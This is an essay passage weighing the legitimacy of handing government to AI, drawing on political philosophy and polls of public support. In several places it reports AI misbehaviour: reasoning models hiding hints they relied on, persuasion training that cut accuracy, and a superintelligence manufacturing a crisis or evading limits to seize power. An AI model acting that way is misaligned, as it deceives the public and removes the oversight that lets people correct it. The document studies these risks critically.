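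So an AI told to do what people want has to choose a way of combining their wishes, and different reasonable ways can produce different governments. A more intelligent AI could work out what follows from each method and find options that nobody had considered, perhaps including one that suits Ann, Ben and Carla. But it couldn't prove that one method is correct, because they disagree about what is fair and not only about the facts. Cottrell and Cockshott similarly argue that anyone who claims one economic system comes closer to the best possible result must first define that result, which is notoriously difficult.

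Markets don't avoid this problem either. They give more weight to people with more money, and leave out much that nobody buys or sells. Mises himself gave the example of a waterworks that would spoil a waterfall. The builders could count the lost tourists, but not the lost beauty.

### Whether society has become too complex for people to govern

Some writers think these difficulties are a bigger problem for human governments than for AI. Atreides (2023), in *The Human Governance Problem*, argues that people can't understand the systems they have built, so they simplify, rely on biases and leave gaps that corrupt officials and companies exploit. He points out that the US tariff schedule is 4,334 pages long. In his view, even a medium-sized city is now too complex for people to run well, but an AI could keep adding computing power until it had enough to study the whole problem.

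His other main example is the Colorado River. Starting with an agreement in 1922, American states divided up 15 million acre-feet of its water a year, more than the river usually carries. Spotting the problem required only comparing the water promised with the river's flow, not understanding a complex system. Eric Kuhn and John Fleck argue in their history *Science Be Dammed* (2019) that lower estimates of the flow were available at the time, but the negotiators preferred a higher one because it made a deal easier. A better estimate from a cleverer adviser therefore might not have changed the agreement.

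The tariff schedule is also less alarming than it sounds, because a bicycle importer has to understand only the few pages about bicycles. Hayek's main point was that a society can use far more knowledge than any one person has, so it isn't necessarily failing when nobody understands all of it. Atreides has a stronger argument when many rules affect one another. An AI that could read all 4,334 pages might find a loophole that no specialist would notice, and it could help officials replace the schedule with a simpler one.

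Atreides wants a varied group of AI systems, based on different human philosophies, to advise governments, starting with a few countries, rather than a single AI to rule. His laboratory builds systems of this kind, so he has a stake in the idea. He says the systems shouldn't simply follow popular opinion, because social media algorithms have distorted it. That complaint may be fair, but it leaves open whose opinion the systems should follow instead.

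Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, objects to picturing a superintelligence as a machine that takes in information and acts on its own. In the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he argues that AI systems become dangerous when developers separate them from people, because they lose the feedback that would keep them stable. He says they also become less useful, because they are no longer part of how people work. He thinks corporations, democracies and religions are already superintelligent, in the sense that they can do things no individual can.

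One of his examples is Kaizen, a Japanese method of improving factories after the Second World War. Managers gave workers carefully chosen information about the whole production process, and the workers used it to improve their own part. Hayek had asked how to give the "man on the spot" the information he needs to fit his decisions in with everyone else's. Kaizen was one answer, and AI could give a better one by telling each worker, nurse or farmer what matters for her decision.

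A defender of central planning could reply that an AI can collect feedback too. It could survey everyone daily and review every complaint, which no human government has done. But it would also have to act on the responses. Thousands of Australians complained about Robodebt, and the government kept sending out bills for years. Companies can go bankrupt if they ignore their customers, as governments can lose elections if they ignore voters. In Toyota's factories, a worker who sees a fault can pull a cord, and the production line stops if nobody fixes the problem in time.

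## Whether rule by AI could be legitimate

Suppose an AI could collect what people know, get honest reports, find compromises that Ann, Ben and Carla can live with, and govern better than any parliament. Philosophers would still ask whether its rule was legitimate, meaning that it had a right to make and enforce laws, and usually that people had some duty to obey. Governing well doesn't obviously give it that right. A man who could invest his neighbour's savings much better than she does still has no right to take over her bank account.

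### The state as a service provider

Scott Alexander argues for AI rule in his Astral Codex Ten essay on handover. On the liberal view, he argues, the state exists to help individuals achieve their own goals by providing services such as public order, coordination and redistribution. If robots collected rubbish more safely and cleanly than humans, cities would use them, and if robot legislators provided order and coordination better than human ones, countries should use those too. He suspects that resistance comes from a nationalist feeling that the ruler should be one of one's own kind.

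He then asks readers to imagine the American election of 2028 with four well-known politicians and an AI, "Claude 10", on the ballot. The AI is smarter than the others, can't lie, wants nothing for itself, and has policy views closer to the reader's than any rival's. White voters who chose Barack Obama in 2008 evidently cared more about ability and character than about having a president who looked like them, and the AI is assumed to have more of both than its rivals. Alexander is comparing the AI with human government in decline rather than good human government, since he thinks fifty more years of politics decaying at the recent rate would probably end in dictatorship, civil war or annihilation.

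The comparison with rubbish collection overlooks that collectors do a job somebody else has set, while a legislature decides which jobs the state should do, who pays for them and what happens to people who refuse. Automating a legislature is more like replacing the council that hires the collectors. In Alexander's example, Claude 10's legitimacy also comes largely from the election. It would have the same claim to office as any other winner, and voters could remove it four years later. If it lost and its makers installed it anyway, it would be a usurper, even though its abilities would be the same.

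### An AI president that takes no bribes

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested more practical advantages. The Greek newspaper Eleftheria, which gives his remarks in translation and without a date, reports that he said an AI president would take no bribes from businessmen, have no personal ambitions, and be able to measure public opinion constantly and decide according to citizens' wishes and interests. *The Sam Altman Effect (Open AI)* (2024), a listener's notes on his conversation with the podcaster Joe Rogan, records an earlier version of the idea, in which an AI could eventually consult every person on earth and work out how best to satisfy their preferences together. He thought such a system was very far away. He seems to apply the idea to companies too, since *Sam Altman chalks up unusual succession plan for ChatGPT parent OpenAI* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that he ultimately wants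 to hand the leadership of OpenAI to an AI.

In Eleftheria's account, the Harvard historian Jill Lepore replied that this was a terrible idea, because people don't want to live under the government of machines and shouldn't. Surveys can test her first claim. She explains the second more clearly in interviews about her book on what she calls the artificial state. In Texas Public Radio's *Author Jill Lepore discusses new book, 'The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State'* (2026), she defines it as "government by machine instead of government by consent", with private corporations running the machines. Harvard FAS's *Jill Lepore on history, dangers of ‘the artificial state’* adds her view that a handful of billionaires, including Altman, steer what looks like rule by machine.

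If she is right about who steers, an AI president wouldn't end bribery. A businessman who couldn't buy the president could try to buy the company that trains it, or an engineer who updates it. Carvalho (2025) similarly argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that keeping AI under human control isn't enough, because it also matters who controls the people in charge of it.

The other attraction Altman sees is that an AI could consult everyone, which is a real advantage over a president who hears mostly from donors. Eleftheria's columnist objects that democracy is more than a continuous opinion poll, partly because people often have no settled opinion until they have argued about a question. Someone may oppose closing her local hospital until she learns that a larger one saves more stroke patients. An AI could have that conversation with her and everyone else. But The New Atlantis' *Sam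 Altman Doesn’t Want To Be Your AI King* points out that people would have to reconcile their wishes for AI with one another before anyone could align AI with them. An AI that asked the questions, led the discussions and combined the answers would control the whole process, and no one else could show that people had wanted something different.

Lepore's historical evidence is less decisive. In Hedges' *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)*, she describes the technocracy movement of the 1930s, which wanted scientists and engineers to run North America without elections, politicians or money, and to replace people's names with numbers. The movement shows that the wish for rule by experts is old, but it never gained power, so it can't show how such rule would have worked. She also argues that digital tools have weakened democracies around the world. Most of those tools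 belong to companies that make money from people's attention, so their record may be a poor guide to a system built to serve voters.

### Knowing better and being in charge

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund accepts that political questions can have correct answers and that some people know them better than others, but he denies that their knowledge gives them the right to rule. He calls this inference the expert/boss fallacy, and his reply to a would-be ruler is, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

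Estlund thinks a justification for political power has to be acceptable to every reasonable point of view. A jury's verdict has authority, even when the jury makes an honest mistake, because people of very different outlooks can accept that trials tend to reach the truth. A vigilante has no such authority, even if he knows who committed the crime. A Catholic and an atheist could both accept a test of an AI's tax forecasts, because the forecasts can be compared with the revenue later collected. They would have trouble agreeing on a test of its judgement about euthanasia, since each might treat the other's preferred answer as proof that the AI had failed.

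Joseph Raz's theory of authority offers more support for rule by AI. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argues that an authority is normally legitimate if people would act better on the reasons they already have by following its directions than by following their own judgement. This "service conception" of authority gives Alexander's picture a philosophical basis. Yet Raz's test applies person by person and subject by subject. An AI might have authority over how an ordinary gardener uses pesticides but not over how a toxicologist does. Raz also makes an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, such as whom to marry. The AI would therefore have authority over only some people on some subjects, and would lose it wherever its directions stopped being better than their own judgement.

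One of Estlund's examples gives more support to the case for AI authority. After a plane crash, a flight attendant orders the passengers to help the injured. One passenger says he never agreed to take orders from her. Estlund thinks he has to obey anyway, because it would be wrong of him to refuse to agree. An AI that was the only thing able to organise the response to a deadly epidemic might have the same kind of authority. But the attendant's authority covers only the rescue and ends when the ambulances arrive.

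### Living at a master's pleasure

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, objects even to a ruler that always treats people well. He starts from a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who said in 1970 that if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. Sparrow thinks that people who needed such luck would already be slaves. He relies on republicanism, a tradition in political thought (unrelated to the American party) whose leading modern defender is Philip Pettit. Pettit holds that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other could make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the powerful party to take account of the other's interests as the other sees them. By this definition, even a kind owner dominates a dog that has the run of the house, because the dog has it only with the owner's permission.

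Sparrow considers the argument that a friendly AI's power wouldn't be arbitrary because it might interfere only for people's good. He replies that a benevolent dictator may do the same, and that power is compatible with freedom only if people can contest it and, in the last resort, overthrow whoever holds it. He also considers an AI that only carries out what people have decided among themselves. He finds some merit in this idea, but writers on superintelligence generally assume that such an AI could defeat any attempt to limit its power, in which case it would obey only as long as it chose to.

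An AI's makers might also guarantee that it would never want to harm anyone. Sparrow admits that this case stretches republican intuitions to their limits, but he thinks people would still be unfree if the AI could harm them if it wanted to. In his view, the guarantee would be enough only if the AI's design made it impossible for it to want to harm them. He doubts that anyone could impose such a design on a superintelligence, and making its motives permanent would also make permanent any mistake in its idea of people's interests.

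Pettit's test for domination is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow thinks people would fail this test under even a friendly superintelligence. They would try to please it, much as employees try to please a manager who could make their lives miserable, and would struggle to make plans while wondering how it might react.

Thomas Simpson's *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) identifies a difficulty in the theory. A person's neighbours could always band together and enslave her. No constitution can remove this power, since a constitution works only while enough people uphold it. If the mere ability to interfere destroyed freedom, nobody would ever have been free. Sparrow could answer that the neighbours would first have to agree and organise, whereas a ruling AI could act alone. This difference is important, but it makes domination depend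 on how easily someone could interfere. An AI whose motives were extremely hard to change might then leave people roughly as free as their neighbours do.

Alexander's essay also answers Sparrow. If machines replace the workers and soldiers who can now refuse a tyrant's orders, a president who commands the machines could dominate everyone as completely as an AI could. Alexander therefore thinks military AIs should be loyal to democracy rather than to any person or group. He admits that this is already a form of handover, but compares it to how citizens now depend on their soldiers' beliefs. If he is right, once such armies exist, people will be able to choose which master they have but not whether to have one.

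Sparrow would avoid that choice by halting research that might lead to superintelligence, so his argument is more useful if states can agree to halt it. His argument also counts against much more than AI government, because a superintelligence that only gave advice would have the same capacity to interfere. Even Sparrow accepts that some circumstances might justify agreeing to become an AI's pet, though he insists that people should see that prospect as a threat, not a promise.

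### Decisions that nobody can follow

John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) is about systems far less powerful than Sparrow's. Algocracy is rule by algorithms, in which computer systems make or tightly constrain public decisions. Danaher's argument has three steps:

1. A legitimate way of making public decisions has to let people take part in it and understand it.
2. Relying on algorithms reduces both participation and understanding.
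3. Growing reliance on algorithms therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Secrecy is part of the problem, but a law could force officials to publish their code and data. Danaher is more concerned that people could read all of it and still not understand how the system produced a decision. In the Dutch childcare scandal, the official examining an application didn't know why the model had scored it as risky, so a parent had nothing specific to dispute.

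Ramos, in *The People v. the Oracle*, discusses a warning from Henry Kissinger and two co-authors that AI will need a different kind of trust from science. Researchers can repeat an experiment, but often nobody can retrace how an AI reached its answer. Szalai explains in *Rule by automation* that Lepore thinks machines have replaced the gods who once gave kings their authority, because machines supposedly know what humans cannot. The Washington Times (2025) reports Altman's fear that society could come to rely on AI systems it doesn't understand and veer off in a strange direction without malice from anyone, and that even an American president could be unable to do better than the AI.

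But people already can't follow much of what governments do. Few importers have read the whole American tariff schedule, and a judge may not know exactly why she believed one witness and not another. An AI could explain every decision to every citizen, in their own language and for as long as they liked.

An AI's explanation of its decision might not give the real reason. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions, then checked whether models that had used a hint mentioned it in their written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old, and newer ones may disclose more. But the researchers could catch the omissions only because they had added the hints themselves, and a taxpayer reading an AI's explanation of her assessment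 would not know what to check for.

A person may not need to follow a machine's reasoning if she can check the result. No doctor could repeat the computer's search for the best set of kidney swaps, but anyone can read the priorities in the formula, and a blood test shows whether a match is likely to work. In the same way, a claimant could challenge a benefit decision if she knew the rule and the facts used against her, and if an independent tribunal could overturn the decision. This answers much of Danaher's objection where a known rule settles the case. It doesn't help much with a decision to close down an industry or go to war, because people would have little to check except the reasoning until it was too late.

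### When nobody answers for a harm

If a minister causes a disaster, people can dismiss her, sue her or put her on trial. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn can leave a "responsibility gap", because their makers can't predict what they will do and their operators can't fully control it. Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) makes a similar argument about autonomous weapons. If such a weapon commits a war crime that neither its programmer nor the commanding officer could have foreseen, it seems unfair to punish either, and punishing the weapon makes no sense. If an AI ruler miscalculates a region's food imports and thousands of people starve, there may likewise be nobody to hold responsible, since its designers may have died decades earlier and the citizens who voted for it meant well.

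The law can fill many such gaps in responsibility by making someone liable without fault, as it often makes employers pay for harm their employees do at work. Albania's Constitutional Court took a similar approach to Diella when it held the responsible official answerable. This works for delegation because the official can stop using the system. After a handover, no official could stop it, so naming a responsible minister would only create another moral crumple zone, in which a person takes the blame for a system they can't control.

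Human rulers often escape responsibility too. The Dutch government resigned over the childcare scandal in January 2021, but Prime Minister Mark Rutte led his party to victory in the election two months later and stayed in office. Danaher himself later argued, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), that some responsibility gaps are welcome. A doctor who must choose which of two patients gets the last ventilator may feel guilty for life either way, and letting a machine choose could spare her that.

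That may be a good reason to delegate an occasional terrible choice, but a weaker reason to hand over a government. Dutch voters knew about the scandal and could have voted Rutte out. The threat of dismissal also makes rulers more careful. An AI might be careful without that threat, but people would still need a way to correct or replace it after it starved a region.

### Comfort without political agency

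The writer Ruxandra Teslo warned in November 2026 that people under a superintelligence could be safe and well supported but have little influence over important public decisions, according to EconoTimes' *Ruxandra Teslo Warns Superintelligent AI Could Leave People Without Political Agency*. She describes an engineer at an AI company who expects human authority to disappear and considers this better than extinction. She says some people trust a superintelligence to repair the failures of politics, while others see no way to resist it. She adds that people who gave up oversight would have no way to know whether the AI was still using its power in their interests.

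Most people already have very little political influence. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that an average American voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. Millions of migrants have chosen to live in countries where they can't vote, often for safety or better pay. If an AI left people free to choose their work, their religion and their friends, many might not miss national politics.

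Migrants often can't vote where they live, but many can go home, and some eventually become citizens. Each American voter had only a tiny chance of deciding the 2008 election, but together they did decide it. After a handover to an AI, voters would decide nothing, even if they all agreed.

How much this matters depends on why people value governing themselves. Someone who values it only as protection against bad rulers could sensibly give it up for an AI that was certain to rule well. Lepore values it for its own sake. She told Harvard FAS that something in people's commitment to democracy dies on the day they post about politics but don't go to the polling station, where they would have talked to the neighbours checking the ballots and bought cookies from the Girl Scouts. Giving this up would be a real loss, though many people might accept it in exchange for a cure for cancer. Alexander's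 suspicion of nationalism doesn't apply to her view, since she would lose just as much if a human dictator of her own nationality abolished the vote.

### Whether consent would settle the matter

Perhaps none of these objections would count if people freely agreed to the AI's rule, but John Stuart Mill thought that some agreements shouldn't bind even the people who make them. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that the law should refuse to enforce a contract in which a man sells himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to abolish it. People do make other irreversible choices, such as donating a kidney, but a donor gives up only her own organ, while a vote to hand over power would also bind everyone who voted against it. If 60% of the world's eight billion people said yes, 3.2 billion would live under a ruler they had rejected. The losers in an ordinary election also live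 under a government they voted against, but they can vote again a few years later.

Whether consent makes AI rule legitimate also depends on the alternatives. Teslo's engineer prefers AI rule to extinction, and nearly everyone would agree if those were the only options. Their agreement would be weak evidence that the ruler had a right to rule. An AI might also create the emergency that leads people to accept its rule. Carvalho retells a cartoon in which a superintelligent yogurt gives the American government instructions for paying off the national debt and warns it to follow them exactly. The government doesn't, the economy collapses, and the yogurt, which had planned all of this, demands supreme executive power in return for a rescue. Carvalho reads the yogurt as standing for a human elite that gains new power from AI, and such an elite could use the same trick.

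An AI might not need an emergency if it could persuade people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested how persuasive 19 language models were on 707 political issues, with nearly 77,000 participants in Britain. Training a model to persuade made it as much as 51% more persuasive, and giving it better instructions about how to argue made it as much as 27% more persuasive. Both methods worked largely by getting the model to make more factual claims. Where they made it more persuasive, they also tended to make its claims less accurate.

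These abilities are already entering politics. The New York Times' *Political Campaigns Have No Idea What’s About to Hit Them* (2026) cites several studies that found chatbots more persuasive than humans, and Lepore observes that voters now ask chatbots how they should vote.

Persuasive AI makes it hard to know what a vote for an AI ruler would mean. Suppose people think an AI is equally likely to be good or bad for them. If a good one would win a referendum 80% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time, a victory raises the chance that it is good from 50% to 80%. Now suppose it is so persuasive that a good one would win 95% of the time and a bad one 90%. After a victory, the chance that it is good is

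0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 0.51

or 51%. The majority could be huge and completely sincere, and people would have learned almost nothing about the AI.

The experiments measured something much smaller than a decision to transfer power. Voters facing that decision would presumably also hear from opponents, who might have persuasive AIs of their own. Convincing people with good arguments isn't manipulation, and if the AI won because it was right, the consent would be as sound as any. But an outsider might find it very hard to tell whether the AI had won through good arguments or manipulation. Human politicians also win elections by deception, though voters who find out can remove them at the next election.

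### Binding people who are not yet born

Even if everyone alive consented to rule by AI, later generations would not have. Thomas Jefferson argued in a 1789 letter to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living. Using mortality tables, he calculated that half of all adults alive at a given time would be dead within about 19 years, and concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that period. Madison replied that this would be disruptive, that some debts pay for things that benefit descendants, and that people who continue to live under a law without repealing it have tacitly accepted it.

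The American constitution has no expiry date, as Madison preferred, but it can be amended. His point about tacit acceptance makes sense only because people could repeal the law if they chose. Carvalho opens his essay by quoting Edmund Burke, a defender of inherited institutions, who wrote in 1790 that a state with no means of change has no means of preserving itself. Teslo similarly objects to a permanent transfer of authority because it could prevent later generations from making their own choices.

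Present generations can't avoid making some choices for later ones. They leave behind debts, cities and a changed climate, and any species that dies out now is gone for good. If refusing an AI ruler led to a war that killed everyone, that would be irreversible too. The risk of such a war could justify giving an AI a great deal of power during a dangerous period. It could justify permanent power only if no revocable arrangement would prevent the war.

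Later generations might also approve of the AI, but their approval would be hard to interpret. A child born under its rule might learn history from it, ask it for advice every day and grow up sincerely believing that it governs well. Children today also learn to admire their country's constitution, but some of their teachers criticise it, and they can see how people live in countries with different ones.

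## What experts, executives and the public say they want

Pollsters have asked about versions of rule by AI since at least 2019. Support for giving AI political power ranges from under 4% in one survey to 75% in another, largely because the pollsters asked about different things. Jill Lepore's claim that people don't want to live under the government of machines is still true of most people in most of these surveys.

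### Deciding better and being allowed to decide

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public involvement in AI, runs an international online survey called Global Dialogues. In several rounds, the group has asked participants whether AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. About 37% agreed in 2025, as did 36.6% in the ninth round, which had 1,103 participants in 69 countries.

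The ninth round also asked participants how they would most like community decisions to be made. Only 3.7% chose to have an AI decide for them. Even if everyone in that 3.7% thought AI would make better decisions than politicians, about nine in ten of all the participants who held that view preferred another arrangement.

These people apparently don't accept that whoever decides better should make the decisions. The project tested this more directly by asking participants to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans. Even then, 70.6% said AI should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. One of the most popular explanations was that humans should decide because they are the ones affected. This reasoning is closer to David Estlund's question about what makes the expert the boss than to Scott Alexander's picture of the state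 as a service provider.

Participants were much more willing to give AI smaller roles:

| What the AI would do | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| Help people understand the issues while they decide | 49.7% |
| Look for common ground whenever that might be useful | 38.0% |
| Apply existing rules to get a quick answer, instead of a longer meeting | 33.0% |
| Write a person's arguments | 30.6% |
| Present a person's arguments | 26.6% |
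| Find common ground that then becomes the basis for new rules | 13.5% |
| Attend a meeting in a person's place | 9.5% |
| Decide on people's behalf | 3.7% |

The top and bottom rows come from a single question about what people would like most, so the 3.7% figure leaves out anyone who would accept AI rule as a second choice. Only 8.4% wanted a human to decide for them. Many participants therefore seem to object to anyone else deciding for them, though a human was more than twice as popular as an AI.

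The project's best-known figure is that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. *How the World Lives with AI* states it in those words, summarising seven rounds with more than 6,000 people. The figure measures trust, while the 37% came from the question about better decisions. The two are easy to confuse, and the project's own *A global snapshot of trust and AI* blurs them by putting a headline about trusting chatbots more than representatives above answers to the question about decisions.

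People can also trust a chatbot more than their representative while trusting neither. A woman who rates her representative's trustworthiness one out of five and her chatbot's two would count towards the 58%, but she would be unlikely to want the chatbot in charge.

The project recruited its ninth-round participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Two thirds were under 35, and the group was more urban and more comfortable with technology than the world's population. The project says the survey isn't a nationally representative poll, so the gap between 37% and 3.7% is more informative than either number alone.

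### American voters under forty

Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* reports far more support for AI rule. The telephone and online survey covered 1,496 likely US voters aged 18 to 39 and ran from 31 October to 2 November 2025. The main question, as printed in The Washington Times (2025), began "If AI continues to improve" and asked whether people would support taking power from most human lawmakers and giving an advanced AI system control of most public policy decisions. Support was 41%, with 49% opposed and 10% unsure. The margin of error was 3 percentage points.

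Rasmussen also found that 36% would let an AI determine people's rights, including rights to speech, religion and property, and 35% would give it control of all the world's largest militaries. In both cases, 56% were opposed. The Washington Times reported comments claiming that at least six in ten respondents opposed each of the three ideas, which overstates the opposition.

The military question comes closest to asking about a single AI that coordinates the world. A clear majority said no, even though respondents were told that the purpose would be to reduce deaths in war and the question apparently didn't mention what might happen if the AI failed or whether anyone could take back control of the armies. The respondents were all young Americans, so even a large majority in favour would not have shown support in other countries, which have most of the world's soldiers.

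The Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, sponsored the poll but wasn't trying to promote rule by AI. Donald Kendal, who directs one of its research centres, called the results stunning and the trend "incredibly dangerous". But a sponsor that wants to raise an alarm benefits from a high number, and the question's premise that AI would keep improving helped to produce one.

### Europe, China and Japan

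Europeans gave similarly mixed answers before chatbots became popular. Bischof's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* reports a January 2019 survey of 2,500 adults in seven European countries by IE University in Spain. A quarter said they would rather have AI than politicians make policy decisions. But 70% said that unchecked technological innovation could do society more harm than good, so some of those who preferred AI may also have been worried about technology.

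IE University's 2021 *European Tech Insights* survey asked 2,769 people in eleven countries whether they supported reducing the number of members of parliament and giving those seats to an algorithm. In Europe 51% were in favour, with large differences between countries. About two thirds of Spaniards supported the idea, and about the same share of British respondents opposed it. In China 75% were in favour, while 60% of Americans were against.

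The two European surveys asked different questions, so support didn't necessarily double in two years. The 2019 question compared AI with politicians, whereas an algorithm with some of the seats would share power with human members, who could outvote it. The Chinese figure is also hard to compare with the others. China's national legislature has never voted down a bill the leadership put before it, so replacing some of its members with software might seem like a small change. People in China may also be careful about what they tell pollsters.

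Researchers from the TrustTracker project later surveyed people in Britain and Japan about members of parliament who use AI. According to *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?*, people were open to MPs using it as a tool but deeply resistant to handing democratic decisions to machines. The article mentions that Conservative MP Tom Tugendhat had criticised colleagues for writing speeches with ChatGPT. MPs who do this still cast their own votes, and voters can still remove them.

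### Life as a well-cared-for pet

Most surveys about who should decide don't describe what life would be like afterwards, but one by the polling firm Blue Rose Research did. It covered a nationally representative sample of just over 2,000 American adults. Koenfucius (2026) reports in *Rule by AI* that one question described a future in which people would live like well-cared-for pets, happy and comfortable, while AI took over almost all work and decisions. Two thirds of respondents rejected this future.

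Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, gives more of the results:

- 68% want humans to make all major decisions.
- 67% have a negative view of a future run by AI.
- 59% reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI.
- 65% oppose a world without work, 20% welcome it and 15% are unsure.
- 58% would press a button to stop AI from advancing.

Teslo stresses that these people were rejecting AI that had gone right, since the questions described futures that AI companies would call a success. Her reading is mostly fair, but respondents may not have believed that such a future would stay pleasant, and anyone who expects the owner to turn cruel has a practical reason to refuse life as a pet. The pet comparison is also insulting. A pollster who offered "a comfortable life in which AI handles public administration" would probably get a friendlier answer, though perhaps not a majority,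 since 59% rejected a world run by superintelligent AI.

Blue Rose has political connections, and a firm looking for effective campaign messages may choose questions that bring out strong feelings. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that usually opposes strict regulation of technology, criticised an earlier Blue Rose survey on AI and the cost of living, noting that its last slide was about which messages increased support for Democrats.

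But a pollster working for a conservative-leaning news service got a similar result on legal rights for AI, which 72% opposed in the Blue Rose poll. The Center Square's *Poll* reports a survey of 2,585 people in early June 2026, in which 77% of registered voters said AI should always be a tool controlled by humans. Only 11% thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood, with no difference between Democrats and Republicans. Support was higher among people under 30, but still only 21%. Such low support is an obstacle for Bentham's Bulldog, whose preferred route to a handover begins with economic and political rights for digital minds.

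### Why the answers differ

Some people who say they want AI to govern may mainly want politicians to stop governing. Kendal thought many respondents to the Rasmussen poll saw institutions as already so broken that AI could hardly make things worse. Robert Wyllie, a political scientist quoted in The Washington Times, likewise took the poll as a sign of young people's dissatisfaction with government, because they are generally more pessimistic about technology than earlier generations were.

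Other evidence supports Wyllie. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October 2026 poll by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos, in which 65% of Americans under 30 said AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. If enthusiasm for AI explained the Rasmussen result, young people should have been more positive about AI than older people. A pollster could test this by offering half the respondents an AI and the other half a panel of retired judges or randomly chosen citizens. If the judges got as much support as the AI, the poll would be measuring anger at lawmakers.

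People may also have different systems in mind when they answer, and those asked about an "advanced AI system" may imagine one that works. Americans are much less impressed by existing AI. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that only 21% thought they could trust information from AI most or almost all of the time. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 28.9% of Americans said generative AI, which writes text and makes images, can operate in the public's best interest.

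Respondents may also forget that somebody has to build and run the system. In the *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, 55% trusted AI chatbots, but only about 34% trusted AI companies. Fewer people might therefore support giving power to "an AI system that OpenAI trains and updates" than to an AI whose maker isn't named.

Careless answers could explain part of the 41% support for AI control of policy. In *Online Opt-In Polls Can Produce Misleading Results* (2024), the Pew Research Center reported that 12% of adults under 30 in an online poll claimed to have a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, as did 24% of respondents who said they were Hispanic. Many of them were presumably clicking through to finish the survey. Rasmussen did part of its poll online, and 50% of its Hispanic respondents would let AI determine people's rights, compared with 29% of white respondents. If one in ten of Rasmussen's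 respondents said yes to everything, support among the rest would be about 34%, still a large minority. Nobody knows how many respondents did this.

The Rasmussen poll also conflicts with others on which voters like the idea. Among its young respondents, 55% of conservatives would let AI control most policy, compared with 28% of liberals. Yet in Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*, a poll of 1,004 registered voters of all ages from February and March 2026, 52% were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans, and very conservative voters were among the most worried. Older conservatives may disagree with younger ones, but the conflict is another reason to treat the 41% cautiously until someone repeats the poll.

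Polls that find strong opposition may overstate it, because people don't always do what they tell pollsters. In Hüholt and Szech's experiments, more people delegated a charity donation to an AI when the donation was real than when it was hypothetical. A voter who says humans should make every major decision might still let an AI choose her pension, her doctor and the candidate she votes for. If many people did this, AI could gain a good deal of power that most of them said they didn't want it to have.

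### What experts expected in 2022

Experts have mostly said what they expect to happen, which may be quite different from what they want. Between 29 June and 8 August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked 540 technology developers, researchers, business leaders and activists whether, by 2035, designers would make AI systems that let people "easily be in control of most tech-aided decision-making" relevant to their lives. *The Future of Human Agency* (Anderson and Rainie, 2023) reports that 56% said no and 44% said yes.

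Pew and Elon invited experts from a database instead of sampling them at random, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply. The split therefore can't show what experts in general believed, and the respondents' arguments are more useful than the percentages.

Many of those who answered no thought the owners of these systems had little reason to give users control. Christopher Savage, a lawyer, accepted that AI could in theory help people make rational decisions in their own interest, but he expected most systems to come from organisations that would rather steer those decisions. J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University thought people would still be in charge in 2035, and that the important question would be which people and whether anyone could hold them accountable.

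Others blamed users. Paul Jones, an information scientist, observed that people can override a search engine's default settings but almost never do. The more often the results please them, the more they trust the automation. Heather Roff, a specialist in military technology, added that people become lazy about watching machines, as the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment did when they had a good AI.

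On the other side, Marc Rotenberg, who runs a centre for AI policy, predicted laws that would require human oversight and shut down systems that didn't meet the standard. Some experts expected companies to protect people's control because customers would demand it. Jeremy Foote, a social scientist, found it hard to imagine people giving up their agency, since they are so creative at finding new ways to use it. Jon Lebkowsky, a digital strategist, thought AI developers understood how hard human judgement is to replace, so AI would support the most consequential decisions about life and health without taking them over completely.

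The argument about customers is weak if Jones is right, because a company gains little by adding controls that nobody uses. Lebkowsky may be right about the people who develop AI, but Robodebt had already shown that officials under pressure to save money may automate decisions that can ruin people. Rotenberg's argument doesn't depend on customers or careful developers, though a law that puts a person in charge can't make that person pay attention.

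The question also combined how a system is designed with how people use it. An expert who expected every AI to have an override button, but expected nobody to use it, could reasonably have answered yes. The public seems to share the concern about how people will use AI. In the October 2026 poll by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos, 62% of Americans saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI.

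### The argument among AI companies in November 2026

Early in November 2026, Sam Altman said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future", according to NDTV Profit. Later that month, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in a post that superintelligence was arriving. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," he said, according to Common Dreams. He wanted the industry to build technology that gives all humans more agency, which he thought would require it to act quite differently than it does now.

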